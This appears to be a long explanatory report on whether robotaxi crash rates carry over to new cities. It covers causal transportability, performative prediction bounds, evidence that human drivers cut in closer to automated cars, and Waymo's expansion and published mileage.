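In this invented example, a robotaxi service opens in A and has 2.0 crashes per million miles over its first 2 million miles. Residents then get used to the cars, and the rate falls to 1.4 for the next 8 million miles. That makes 15.2 expected crashes in 10 million miles, or 1.52 per million. The operator uses this overall rate as its forecast for B.

| Crashes per million miles | Site A | Site B |
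|---|---|---|
| When the service is new | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| After people adapt | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| A's whole record, used as the forecast | 1.52 | 1.52 |

When the service opens in B, the forecast is too low by 1.08. Of this error, 0.6 comes from the difference between the places, since B's rate is 2.6 and A's was 2.0 when its residents were also new to the cars. The other 0.48 comes from A's residents having adapted, which lowered their rate from 2.0 to 1.52, while B's residents have not yet done so.

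If people in B adapted as people in A did, their rate would fall by 0.6, to 2.0, and the error would shrink from 1.08 to 0.48. If they instead learned to cut in and their rate rose by 0.8, to 3.4, the error would grow to 1.88.

Correcting for the place helps less once drivers there adapt. An operator that knew B's roads were worse by 0.6 would forecast 2.12 for B, which removes more than half of the error at launch but only about a third of the error after B's drivers have learned to cut in. More driving in A doesn't fix the problem either. Another 90 million miles at 1.4 would bring A's record to 1.41, which is more precise for A but forecasts B's first months slightly less well.

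### When a result can be carried to another population

In this example, the operator could not have observed the 0.6 difference between crash rates before opening in B and would have had to calculate it from B's roads. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out when such a calculation is valid. They complain that researchers readily list "threats" to generalisation but seldom state the assumptions that would permit it. They call a result *transportable* if it can be calculated for the target population from experiments in the source population and observations in both.

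Their main example is a randomised trial of a treatment in Los Angeles. Researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can reweight the age-specific results by New York's ages:

$$P^*(y\mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here $x$ is the treatment, $y$ the outcome and $z$ the age group. The star marks New York, and $do(x)$ means that someone sets the treatment from outside, as in an experiment.

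The same formula can supply the missing 0.6. Suppose that when people are new to robotaxis, the cars have 1 crash per million miles on wide streets and 3 on narrow ones. In A, the miles are split equally between the two, so the starting rate is 2.0. In B, 80 per cent of the miles are on narrow streets, so the formula gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6, which is the correct starting rate.

Now suppose that adaptation in A has lowered both rates by 30 per cent, to 0.7 and 2.1. The same calculation gives 1.82 for B, but the actual rate there rises to 3.4. The error comes from assuming that a given type of street has the same crash rate in both places, when that rate now depends on what local drivers have learned.

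Pearl and Bareinboim make such assumptions visible with *selection diagrams*. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a square node points to every variable whose causes might work differently in the two populations. Leaving out a square node means assuming that the variable's causes work the same way in both. The reweighting formula is valid if the measured traits are *S-admissible*, meaning that once we know them and the treatment, the outcome does not depend on which population a person belongs to.

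Data alone cannot show which diagram is right. Suppose the researchers recorded language skills but not age. Language skills vary with age and have no effect of their own on the outcome. If the two cities' scores differ because New Yorkers are older, the Los Angeles result may need adjusting. If they differ because New Yorkers of the same ages learn the language earlier, the result applies unchanged, and adjusting it would introduce an error. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that both explanations can fit the same observed data. A traffic survey could have this problem with car horns. More honking in B might mean that drivers there are less patient, or only that honking is the local custom.

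People's response to a robotaxi is harder still, because the treatment itself changes it. Pearl and Bareinboim's closest case is a drug that affects a disease partly through a biological marker $z$, such as cholesterol. If the populations differ only in how the drug changes the marker, the right formula is

$$P^*(y\mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z\mid x)$$

For a robotaxi, $z$ could be the number of cut-ins. Data from A could supply the probability of a crash for each number of cut-ins, provided that a cut-in is equally dangerous in both towns. But $P^*(z\mid x)$ is the distribution of cut-ins in B with robotaxis present. Drug researchers can estimate the corresponding distribution from New Yorkers who already take the drug, but before launch nobody in B has driven near a robotaxi, so B has no data for estimating it.

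If the difference in response is unmeasured and affects the outcome directly, transport can fail even when people in the target population already use the treatment. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove this for a small diagram in which a hidden factor influences both who takes the treatment and what happens to them, and the populations differ in how the outcome arises. They construct two models that agree on every experiment in the source population and on everything researchers could observe in the target, so more data of the same kinds could never show which model was true. But if everyone in the target population had to take the treatment, the outcome would occur half the time in one model and every time in the other.

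Bareinboim and Pearl also give an algorithm that finds a valid formula whenever the diagram permits one. When it finds none, the diagram's assumptions are too weak to determine the answer. Adding stronger assumptions, such as that effects simply add together, can sometimes make the answer calculable, but someone still has to justify them for the town in question.

### Guarantees when people respond to predictions

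Learning theorists have studied how much old data can reveal about a model's performance after people respond to it. The most favourable results assume that the form of the response is known. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, consider a classifier whose yes-or-no prediction $h(x)$ changes the chance of the outcome in a straight-line way:

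$$P_{\text{after}}(Y=1\mid x) = a\,P_{\text{before}}(Y=1\mid x) + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ may differ between the two predictions. Suppose a road has a 60 per cent chance of heavy traffic. If a navigation app predicts heavy traffic, drivers avoid the road, and with $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0$ the chance falls to 42 per cent. If the app predicts a clear road, more drivers take it, and with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$ the chance rises to 68 per cent.

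Anyone who knows these constants can estimate a classifier's performative risk from data collected before deployment. Kirev and colleagues prove that when the constants are known, every family of classifiers that is learnable in the ordinary sense remains learnable. "Learnable" means that with enough data, a method will very probably find a classifier close to the best in the family. They extend the analysis to constants that are known only approximately. If the response can be anything, learning from old data alone is impossible. Constants measured in A would therefore help in B only if drivers in both towns responded in the same way.

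#### The cost of ignoring the response

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that ignoring the response leads to an unavoidable error. They assume that a person's outcome is some function of that person's traits plus $\alpha$ times the prediction, and that the traits stay the same. An analyst collects data while model $f_\theta$ is in use and fits the best predictor of outcomes from traits. The operator then replaces $f_\theta$ with $f_\phi$. The increase in the predictor's loss, $\Delta R$, satisfies

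$$\frac{\mu}{2}\,\alpha^2 d^2 \;\le\; \Delta R \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\alpha^2 d^2$$

where $d^2$ is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions, and $\mu$ and $\gamma$ are the least and greatest curvature of the loss. The proof also requires that neither model makes random choices and that the analyst's family of predictors includes the best one for the original data.

For half the squared error, $\mu$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, so the two limits are equal. In the towns with different cut-in rates, $\alpha$ is the local response $e$. An operator that trains on pre-launch data and deploys $\theta = 1$ has an additional loss of 0.02 in A, where $e$ is 0.2, and 0.18 in B, where $e$ is 0.6. The additional loss is nine times as large in B, although the training data from the two towns were the same.

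Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also prove that data from a single population may not be enough to identify even that population's own response. If a model always gives the same prediction to people with the same traits, researchers cannot separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the traits without further assumptions. Adding randomness to the predictions solves this. If the effects of traits and predictions add together, researchers can instead use a model more complex than the real relationship between traits and outcomes, or compare people just above and just below the threshold of a yes-or-no prediction.

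A robotaxi operator could use the first solution by randomly varying how long its cars wait at junctions in A. This would show how A's drivers react to longer waits, but not how B's would. The underlying model also fits traffic imperfectly. It assumes that each person's outcome depends only on the prediction for that person, but drivers can learn from watching others cut in.

#### Bounds that need the new distribution

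Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, avoid assuming a particular response in their general results. They compare a classifier's error on the source data, $\text{Err}_S(h)$, with its error on the distribution that it brings about, $\text{Err}_{\mathcal{D}(h)}(h)$:

$$\text{Err}_{\mathcal{D}(h)}(h) \le \text{Err}_S(h) + \lambda + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}}$$

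Here $\lambda$ is the smallest total error that any single classifier in the family could have on the two distributions. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest difference between the distributions in how often any two classifiers in the family disagree.

They also prove a lower bound on the larger of the two errors, which must be at least half the amount by which the shift in real outcomes exceeds the shift in predicted outcomes. Suppose that after a bank deploys a model, actual defaults rise from 10 to 30 per cent of borrowers, while predicted defaults rise from 10 to 15 per cent. Outcomes have shifted by 20 points and predictions by 5, so the model's error must be at least 7.5 per cent either before or after the change. This too follows from the triangle inequality. A model can be accurate on both distributions only if its predictions shift about as much as the outcomes do.

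Chen and colleagues write that one version of this lower bound can be computed without deploying the classifier. But its formula uses the distribution of people's traits and outcomes after they respond, which they later concede generally cannot be computed before deployment. Their numerical results come from assumed responses. In one example, people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and people can try to raise their score by up to 0.1 to pass a threshold. Suppose the classifier that is best after people respond has a 5 per cent error on the old data. Then the classifier that is best on the old data does at most 5.8 percentage points worse than that one after people respond. This limit depends on the assumed 0.1 and on other assumptions about how people change their scores.

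#### From a sample to a population

*Performative Learning Theory* gives guarantees that hold even when the form of the response is unknown. An institution trains a model on $n$ people drawn at random from a population, and the model's predictions may then change the sample, the population or both. The guarantees require a strongly convex loss that changes smoothly, and a population whose next state depends only to a limited degree on its present state and on the model.

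Let $m$ be the largest number of people in the sample whose data change in any one round. The paper calls $m/n$ the *response rate* and uses it to limit the share $s$ of the whole population that reacts:

$$s < \frac{m}{n} + q(\delta)\sqrt{\frac{m}{n^2}\Big(1-\frac{m}{n}\Big)}$$

This holds with probability approximately $1-\delta$, and $q(\delta)$ is about 1.64 for 95 per cent confidence. The main theorems then bound how much worse the model can be than the best available one. Part of this bound is sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Another part depends on the response rate and shrinks only if a smaller share of people respond. When the response is strong enough, that part grows exponentially with the number of times the institution retrains on the altered sample.

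In the worst case, people in the sample behave as the model predicted and everyone else does the opposite, so the model looks most reliable where the institution can check it. For the tightest guarantee, the paper recommends using the original model outside the sample and the later rounds only to improve the estimate of the response rate.

The paper illustrates one of these bounds with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one changed entry in their data after 14 days, a response rate of 3 per cent. The bound on the gap between the retrained model's loss on the original population and its loss on the altered sample is 0.3, of which 0.01 comes from sampling and 0.29 from the response. That is wide, given that 97 per cent of the sample did not change and that a model giving everyone a 50 per cent chance of staying unemployed would have a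 loss of 0.69. The paper calls the exercise a mere illustration, because a real application would need historical records of predictions, which are usually unavailable.

These guarantees do not cover a move from A to B, because they require the first sample to be drawn at random from the population of interest. In one of the paper's own examples, a company tests a routing app in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area, but San Francisco's drivers are not a random sample of the Bay Area's. An app company could meet the condition by giving the new model to randomly chosen users in the target area, but a robotaxi operator cannot choose who meets its cars. A robotaxi trial in B would also already be a deployment there.

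### Do measured differences predict unmeasured ones?

Worst-case bounds may be too pessimistic if places with similar measured traits also tend to have similar unmeasured ones. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested this with 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same social science experiments. They forecast the result at a target site from a source site's data and the target's demographic traits, such as age, gender and education.

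Even after adjustment for these traits, ranges meant to contain the target's result 95 per cent of the time did so less often than that, and sometimes less often than unadjusted ranges. Jin and colleagues also cite earlier work on welfare-to-work programmes, in which measured traits explained less than 10 per cent of the differences between sites.

Jin and colleagues did find, however, that the unexplained difference between two sites was usually smaller than the difference in their measured traits when both were put on a common scale. Forecasts that used the measured difference as a limit on the unexplained one reached the intended accuracy with much narrower ranges than worst-case methods. A plausible reason is that many small, unrelated influences disturb measured and unmeasured traits to a similar degree.

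Jin and colleagues restrict this finding to settings like their own, where researchers try to repeat the same study and the differences between sites are accidental. Differences in how towns adapt to a robotaxi are less likely to be accidental, because drivers in one town respond to the same cars, gain from the same manoeuvres and copy one another. Towns A and B matched on every trait measured before launch, so a forecaster using this rule would have expected almost no unmeasured difference between them.

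## Do people behave differently around robotaxis, and does this vary between countries?

In the invented towns A and B, $e$ measured how readily local drivers exploit a cautious car. Game theory gives a reason to expect $e$ to be above zero wherever robotaxis drive. In most experiments and traffic recordings, people come closer to an automated car when the car is the one that has to react. The evidence is limited, and very little of it compares countries.

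### The yielding game

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats a street crossing as a game of chicken between a pedestrian and a car. The same reasoning applies to a driver who wants to cut in. Each side can go or give way. In the invented payoffs below, getting through first is worth 1, waiting is worth 0 and a crash is worth -1,000. The road user's payoff comes first in each cell.

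| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Road user takes the gap | 1, 0 | −1,000, −1,000 |
| Road user waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

A road user can't be sure that a human driver will yield. If the driver fails to yield with probability $p$, taking the gap has an average payoff of $(1-p) - 1000p$, which is positive only when $p$ is below about one in a thousand. If drivers fail to yield once in a hundred times, it is better to wait. If a car always yields, $p$ is zero and taking the gap is always better.

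Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, call taking the gap a dominant strategy in this situation. But taking the gap is best only if the car yields, because waiting would be better if the car kept going. The prediction therefore depends on whether people expect the car to yield.

It also depends on the car being able to stop. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes hard needs more than 20 metres, so it cannot stop in time for someone who steps out ten metres ahead. The game assumes that people recognise the car as automated, that they care only about time and injury, and that nothing they do affects the next encounter. Whether each of these assumptions is true could vary between cities.

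### Cutting in front of a Waymo car

Alhuraish and colleagues looked for the predicted behaviour in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recordings of the traffic around Waymo's cars. They used 25,906 recordings of about nine seconds each. A program picked out cut-ins, in which a human driver changed lanes and ended up less than 25 metres ahead of another vehicle. It found 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of nearby human-driven vehicles.

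Drivers cutting in left a median gap of 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. They also cut in faster in front of Waymo cars, at a median of 51.7 km/h compared with 37.7 km/h. Alhuraish and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only cases in which the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. The median gap was still smaller in front of Waymo cars, at 7.51 metres across 291 cut-ins, compared with 9.25 metres across 1,007 cut-ins in front of human drivers.

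The very smallest gaps show the opposite pattern.

| Gap when the car entered the lane | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

Gaps under five metres were not more common ahead of Waymo cars, as they should be if drivers simply wanted less room there. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the car's reliable braking prevents the tightest gaps from lasting. In the two seconds after a cut-in, the Waymo car slowed by a median of 2.42 km/h, compared with 1.42 km/h for human drivers.

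The researchers also acknowledge that the car's own driving may cause the whole difference. Waymo's cars keep a longer distance from the vehicle ahead, which leaves room for cut-ins that a human driver following closely would block. Drivers could therefore leave different gaps in front of the two kinds of vehicle without changing their habits. The comparison vehicles could also be up to 75 metres away, in denser or lighter traffic, and matching speeds does not fully correct for that.

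Alhuraish and colleagues also cite the speed of drivers who cut in as support for deliberate exploitation. The median driver who cut in ahead of the Waymo car was travelling 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h for cut-ins ahead of human drivers. They describe this as a higher closing speed, but a faster car in front is pulling away. The gap was closing in only 61 of the 706 cases, and in those the estimated time to a collision did not differ significantly from that in cut-ins ahead of human drivers.

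Some of the measurements are also hard to reconcile. By the definitions given, the smallest distance during the manoeuvre cannot be larger than the gap at the moment of entry, because entry is part of the manoeuvre. Yet for the Waymo car, the median smallest distance is 12.10 metres and the median gap at entry is 7.58 metres.

The study also does not show that people cut in ahead of Waymo cars more often than ahead of human drivers. The program found 4.5 times as many cut-ins ahead of human drivers, but each recording has only one Waymo car and may have many other vehicles. Comparing the rates would require counting the opportunities to cut in ahead of each group.

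Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared Waymo's recordings with video of driverless taxis that they filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix and neighbouring Chandler in January 2023. Waymo's dataset contained too few short following distances and abrupt decelerations. Waymo smooths each vehicle's path using both earlier and later frames, which can remove sudden movements. Smoothing probably affects cut-ins ahead of both kinds of vehicle, so it casts more doubt on the exact distances than on the difference between them.

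The age of the data matters more for applying the finding to new places. Waymo has added maps and sensor data to the dataset since 2021 but no new recordings of driving. The recordings mostly show how its cars drove before then, so the two-metre difference describes how people responded to software that Waymo has since replaced.

### The same car with a different label

An experiment can remove the problem of following distance by making the automated car and the ordinary car drive identically. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) did this on a quiet, straight road in the Netherlands. The same professional driver drove the same Toyota Prius in every run. In some runs, he kept his hands visible at the top of the steering wheel. In others, he held the wheel low, and the car had a fake laser sensor on the roof and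 a "Self-driving" sticker.

Eighteen men drove their own cars and met the Prius ten times each, including a trial run. In each run, they first watched it approach at 40 km/h and lowered a hand to mark the last moment at which they would still have pulled out in front of it. They then followed the Prius for about a kilometre and overtook it when it slowed down.

Drivers accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the car when it looked automated. Halfway through the automated runs, some drivers read a note saying that the self-driving car avoids risks and predicts other road users accurately. The average gap they accepted then fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds, and the gap they left after overtaking fell from 1.7 to 1.3 seconds. A note warning that the car might miss changes around it made no significant difference. Drivers said they felt safe because they could see a person inside who could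 take over.

When participants followed the car, their distance did not depend on the label. Half stayed further back from the "automated" car and half came closer. Soni and colleagues attribute the pattern to who has to keep the situation safe. Drivers who pull out or move back in after overtaking rely on the car behind to react, while drivers who are following control the distance themselves. Alhuraish and colleagues wrongly cite the experiment as evidence that people also follow automated cars more closely.

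Because the Prius drove the same way under both labels, drivers' beliefs about automated cars must explain the difference. This is stronger evidence for the yielding game than the Waymo recordings. However, the experiment was small, and participants signalled when they would pull out instead of actually doing so. All were experienced male drivers, most with a technical background. They had also been shown how to tell the two versions apart, which may have suggested that the researchers were looking for a difference in behaviour.

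### Following an automated car

Other studies report people following automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. In an American field test, Rahmati and colleagues (2019) had nine drivers follow an automated Chevrolet Bolt. According to a summary by Soni and colleagues, the drivers left less room behind it than behind a human-driven car and drove more smoothly. *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior* (Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in China in which ten drivers each made 14 runs at up to 60 km/h. Drivers who believed in the technology followed the automated car more closely than the human-driven one, while sceptics stayed further back. Those with no strong view drove the same way behind both.

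Recordings from real traffic suggest that people follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. Wen and colleagues (2022) found in Waymo data that drivers left a shorter time gap behind automated cars. In *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, Wen, Jian and He (2023) fitted a standard car-following equation to each recorded encounter, and the best-fitting values differed significantly depending on whether the car in front was automated. *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* (2023) combines recordings from cars run by the ride-hailing company Lyft with another traffic dataset, and reports shorter and less variable following times behind automated cars.

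Reviewers of this work disagree about some basic findings. Alhuraish and colleagues write that Wen and colleagues' 2022 study found more erratic driving behind automated cars. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite, along with longer times to a potential collision. People may therefore follow automated cars more closely without coming nearer to a crash, if those cars move more steadily.

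*Beyond behavioural change* (Jiao and colleagues, 2024) examines whether people need to have changed their habits at all. It uses Lyft's recordings to check three other explanations for the shorter distances:

- Researchers may have recorded people behind automated cars and behind human drivers in different traffic conditions.
- Automated cars may vary less in how they drive, so that their followers need less room for surprises.
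- Automated cars may have a different average driving style, to which any driver would respond by following at a different distance.

All three contributed to the difference. Similarly, the mix of cars and trucks ahead explained the changing gaps in the simulator study by Chen and colleagues.

This may explain why Soni and colleagues found no difference in following distance. If people follow automated cars closely because those cars drive steadily, the effect should disappear when a human drives both versions in the same way. Another possible reason is the low accuracy of that experiment's satellite positioning. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (2026) varied the lead car's appearance and driving style separately in a simulator. Its participants left less space behind automated cars, both when stopped and moving.

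A robotaxi's safety record may transfer less well to a new city if it depends partly on how people react to knowing the car is automated, because residents there may have heard different things about automated cars. Reactions to the car's steady driving should carry over with the software, provided the traffic is similar.

### Two fleets at all-way stops

At an American all-way stop, every driver must stop and nobody has permanent priority, so drivers must work out who goes first. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues extracted about 2,600 encounters at such junctions from Waymo's and Lyft's recordings. Lyft's cars were more cautious than Waymo's. When a human driver crossed first, a Lyft car reached the point where their paths crossed an average of 7.35 seconds later, compared with 5.33 seconds for a Waymo car.

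Going by their counts, the human driver went first in 57 per cent of encounters with automated Lyft cars and 40 per cent of those with Waymo cars. To see whether drivers were taking the automated car's turn, the researchers estimated several times a second which vehicle would arrive first if both kept their current speeds. Drivers who went ahead of a Lyft car had more often been on course to arrive second than drivers who went ahead of a Waymo car. This suggests that people more often took advantage of the Lyft cars, which drove more timidly.

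Lyft's cars also needed to brake harder than Waymo's to avoid a human driver who went first, averaging 0.65 metres per second squared in crossing traffic, compared with 0.39 for Waymo's. The researchers conclude that people bullied Lyft's cars more, but human drivers in the Lyft recordings needed almost the same braking, 0.61. The braking figures therefore don't show that people treated Lyft's cars worse than they treated each other.

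Local habits could also account for part of the difference, because all of Lyft's data came from Palo Alto and Waymo's came from six American cities. If the cars' driving style explains most of it, then $e$ depends on the fleet as well as on the town. One company's safety record would then be a poor guide to how residents would treat another company's cars, even on the same streets.

Automated cars also seemed to confuse some drivers. Human drivers needed to brake harder when following an automated car through the junction than when following another human driver. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues suggest that people could not tell whether the automated car was yielding or going. As residents get to know the cars, this confusion might fade, but they might also exploit the cars more.

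### Do habits change with exposure?

Almost no field data follow people through months of exposure. Soni and colleagues write that adaptation happens mainly with long-term contact, and they recommend longer studies. *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, a simulator study, also recommends them. More than 90 per cent of its participants drove significantly differently among automated vehicles, but they changed in different ways, so the overall size of the adaptation remained unclear.

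Most of the comparisons described so far cover a single stage of people's exposure to robotaxis. If drivers leave smaller gaps ahead of a Waymo car than ahead of a human driver, they may have learned to do so from experience, read that the cars are cautious, or simply used the space the car left.

Soni and colleagues report some change in drivers' behavior within a single session. Drivers who slowed down behind the "automated" car before overtaking it moved back in closer to it with each encounter. Drivers who overtook without slowing down showed no such trend. Drivers who trusted the car more also accepted smaller gaps ahead of it. But less aggressive drivers did the same with the ordinary car, so part of the change may reflect growing confidence with the test as a whole.

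Waymo's public recordings can't fill this gap because they last at most 20 seconds, and Zhang and colleagues point out that such short clips leave out information about how drivers adapt over a series of signals and merges. The closest thing to a later measurement is Zhang and colleagues' own helicopter footage from 2023. It differs from the older recordings, but the software, streets and measuring equipment had also changed, and they don't attribute the difference to any one of these changes.

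Whether people's first reaction, which is all that a short experiment captures, predicts their later habits is therefore unknown.

### When the car pushes back

The yielding game changes if the car can respond when people exploit it. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this in an online game. A participant and a virtual self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whichever started closer to it had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took.

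The control group met a car that always backed off to avoid a collision. For the other group, the car followed the same rules until a participant forced it off the bridge or blocked it. In the next round, the car crossed the bridge first, driving very slowly and honking. If the participant behaved fairly in that round, the car went back to the original rules.

The researchers chose the punishment by solving a constrained problem. Let $\pi$ be the car's strategy, $M(\pi)$ the participant's best reply to it, and $V_{\text{car}}$ and $V_{\text{human}}$ the two payoffs. The car chooses

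$$\max_{\pi}\; V_{\text{car}}(\pi, M(\pi)) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{\text{human}}(\pi, M(\pi)) \le \theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the most the participant may earn in a punishment round, not the planned number of cut-ins as in the robotaxi example. The formula gives the punishment that costs the car least. When $\theta$ was two cents, the car blocked the bridge for about 18 seconds. Under a harsher method, the car would have blocked the bridge indefinitely, which would have cost it a lot too.

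About 15 per cent of participants in each group never bullied the car. Of those who did, all 16 in the control group did it again, compared with 17 of 31 in the group whose car retaliated. People usually took a few rounds to discover that the car would back off, and after that the control group tended to exploit this at every opportunity. One participant wrote that the car was "completely submissive".

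This is clear evidence that people can learn to exploit a yielding machine within minutes, and that retaliation can discourage them. But it comes from a game with a few cents at stake and no risk of injury. The car honked as well as retaliating, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of honking and retaliation. On a real street, a car that blocked a bridge for 18 seconds would also delay everyone behind it. A robotaxi that retaliated at the next encounter would have to recognise the same driver.

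Waymo has made a milder change. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company's cars in San Francisco had begun to drive more assertively. Waymo said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that it needed more confident driving to expand in such a busy city. This is co-adaptation, although Waymo did not give bullying as a reason.

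In the yielding game, a more assertive car has a higher $p$, the chance that it will not give way. With the invented payoffs, waiting becomes the better choice for other road users once $p$ is just over one in a thousand. A robotaxi might therefore not need to drive aggressively to discourage cut-ins, as long as people can't be certain that it will yield.

Changing the software also creates a temporary risk. Residents who learned that the cars always give way may keep acting on that belief after it stops being true. People in a city where the service starts with the new software won't have formed that habit. An old site could therefore be less safe than a new one for a while, even though its residents have had far more exposure to the cars.

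Alhuraish and colleagues recommend a change in the other direction, adding an extra buffer of at least two metres where cars may cut in. This would give the robotaxi more time to react, but it would also leave more room for the next driver, so cut-ins could become more frequent, as they did when the invented operator planned for more of them. Alhuraish and colleagues also ask whether regulators should let automated cars vary their behaviour a little, so that people find them harder to exploit.

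### What differs between countries?

People can exploit the fact that a car is automated only if they notice that it is. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether cyclists on a Dutch university campus would notice a missing driver. Each of 37 cyclists passed an oncoming Toyota Yaris four times without being told anything about it. In half of the encounters, the experimenter driving the car wore a costume that looked like an empty car seat. In interviews afterwards, only 30 per cent of the cyclists mentioned the missing driver unprompted. When the researchers then asked them to look for a driver, they answered correctly 93 per cent of the time.

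Earlier studies with pedestrians used more conspicuous cars, and people noticed the missing driver in about 80 to 90 per cent of encounters. Robotaxis with large roof sensors are probably easier to recognise than the Yaris. But residents of a city with no robotaxis may not know what the sensors mean, while people in San Francisco have had years to learn. Researchers comparing countries could therefore mistake differences in recognition for differences in national culture.

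The driving experiments that Soni and colleagues review, together with their own, cover several countries. In the table, "platoon" means a line of automated vehicles travelling close together.

| Country | Setting | Drivers | Behaviour near automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Field test | 9 | Followed more closely |
| China | Field test | 10 | Believers followed more closely, sceptics less closely |
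| Netherlands | Field test | 18 | Accepted smaller gaps in front, no overall change in following |
| Germany | Simulator | 17 | Accepted gaps at junctions more often when short of time |
| United Kingdom | Simulator | 42 | Followed other vehicles more closely when near a platoon |
| South Korea | Simulator | 30 | Took longer to change lanes near a platoon |

The Korean drivers seem to have been more hesitant, which the researchers attributed to the mental strain of driving beside a platoon. But no two of these experiments used the same task, vehicle and selection of drivers, so the table does not show that Koreans are more cautious than Germans. Even the ten people in the Chinese experiment responded in opposite ways, so a city's mix of believers and sceptics could matter more than which country it is in.

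What people have heard about robotaxis may affect how they behave around them. Soni and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which cyclists yielded to automated cars more often after reading negative information about them. In their own experiment, drivers came closer to automated cars after receiving positive information, while negative information had no clear effect. A widely reported crash or a successful publicity campaign before robotaxis arrive could therefore change how residents treat them.

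Studies of pedestrians have come closer to a direct comparison between countries. Currano and colleagues (2018) used a car with a hidden driver in Mexico, and Berge and colleagues note some playfulness in how pedestrians there responded. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors of Netherlands, US and Mexico Pedestrians Encountering Hidden-Driver Vehicles* (Li, Currano and colleagues, 2020) repeated the method in the Netherlands and compared the results with the earlier American and Mexican data. Dutch pedestrians, too, behaved differently when the car seemed to have no driver, and tended to look at it for longer. The shared method makes the studies easier to compare, but the streets and crossings differed. Longer looks at an unfamiliar car are also a sign of curiosity, which will probably fade as people get used to it.

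The clearest difference between countries comes from the laboratory. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people in Japan and the United States played economic games with either a human or an artificial partner. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by betraying a partner who cooperates, but both earn more by cooperating than by betraying each other. Americans cooperated less with artificial partners than with human ones, while Japanese participants treated the two about equally.

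Guilt is a possible explanation. Americans reported less guilt about exploiting a machine than about exploiting a person, while in Japan the difference was much smaller. This is evidence against the yielding game's assumption that people care only about time and injury. In the bridge game, too, some people never bullied the car even though they would have gained by it.

Neither experiment measures behaviour in traffic, where a driver who cuts in risks a collision, has other drivers watching and may think of the robotaxi's passenger as the person being inconvenienced. Habits of yielding to human drivers also differ between cities and may matter more than attitudes to machines. An operator moving from San Francisco to Tokyo would have some reason to expect less exploitation there, but it couldn't use the games to estimate how many fewer cut-ins its cars would face.

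## What happened to robotaxi safety figures when services moved to new cities?

Waymo has taken its robotaxis to more than a dozen American cities and publishes their driverless mileage, which is needed to calculate crash rates. Its figures are therefore the best available check on whether a safety record holds in new cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* describes Waymo as the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases this mileage.

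### From one city to fourteen

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited operation in Austin in 2024. Atlanta followed in 2025. Dallas and Houston opened in February 2026 to people on an interest list, and in August to everyone. Denver, San Diego and Tampa joined in September, bringing the total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October, Waymo enlarged five of its service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It also has approval to start in Sacramento (CBS News, *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego*) and plans services in London, Munich and Singapore.

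By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, 89 per cent of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. It publishes crash rates for those three areas, Austin and Atlanta. It leaves out places with too few miles for a statistical comparison, so the cities that opened in 2026 have no published rate. This is statistically sensible, but it means the public sees crash data from a city's first months, when residents have the least experience of the cars, only after Waymo has combined it with data from later months.

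### Counting crashes on both sides

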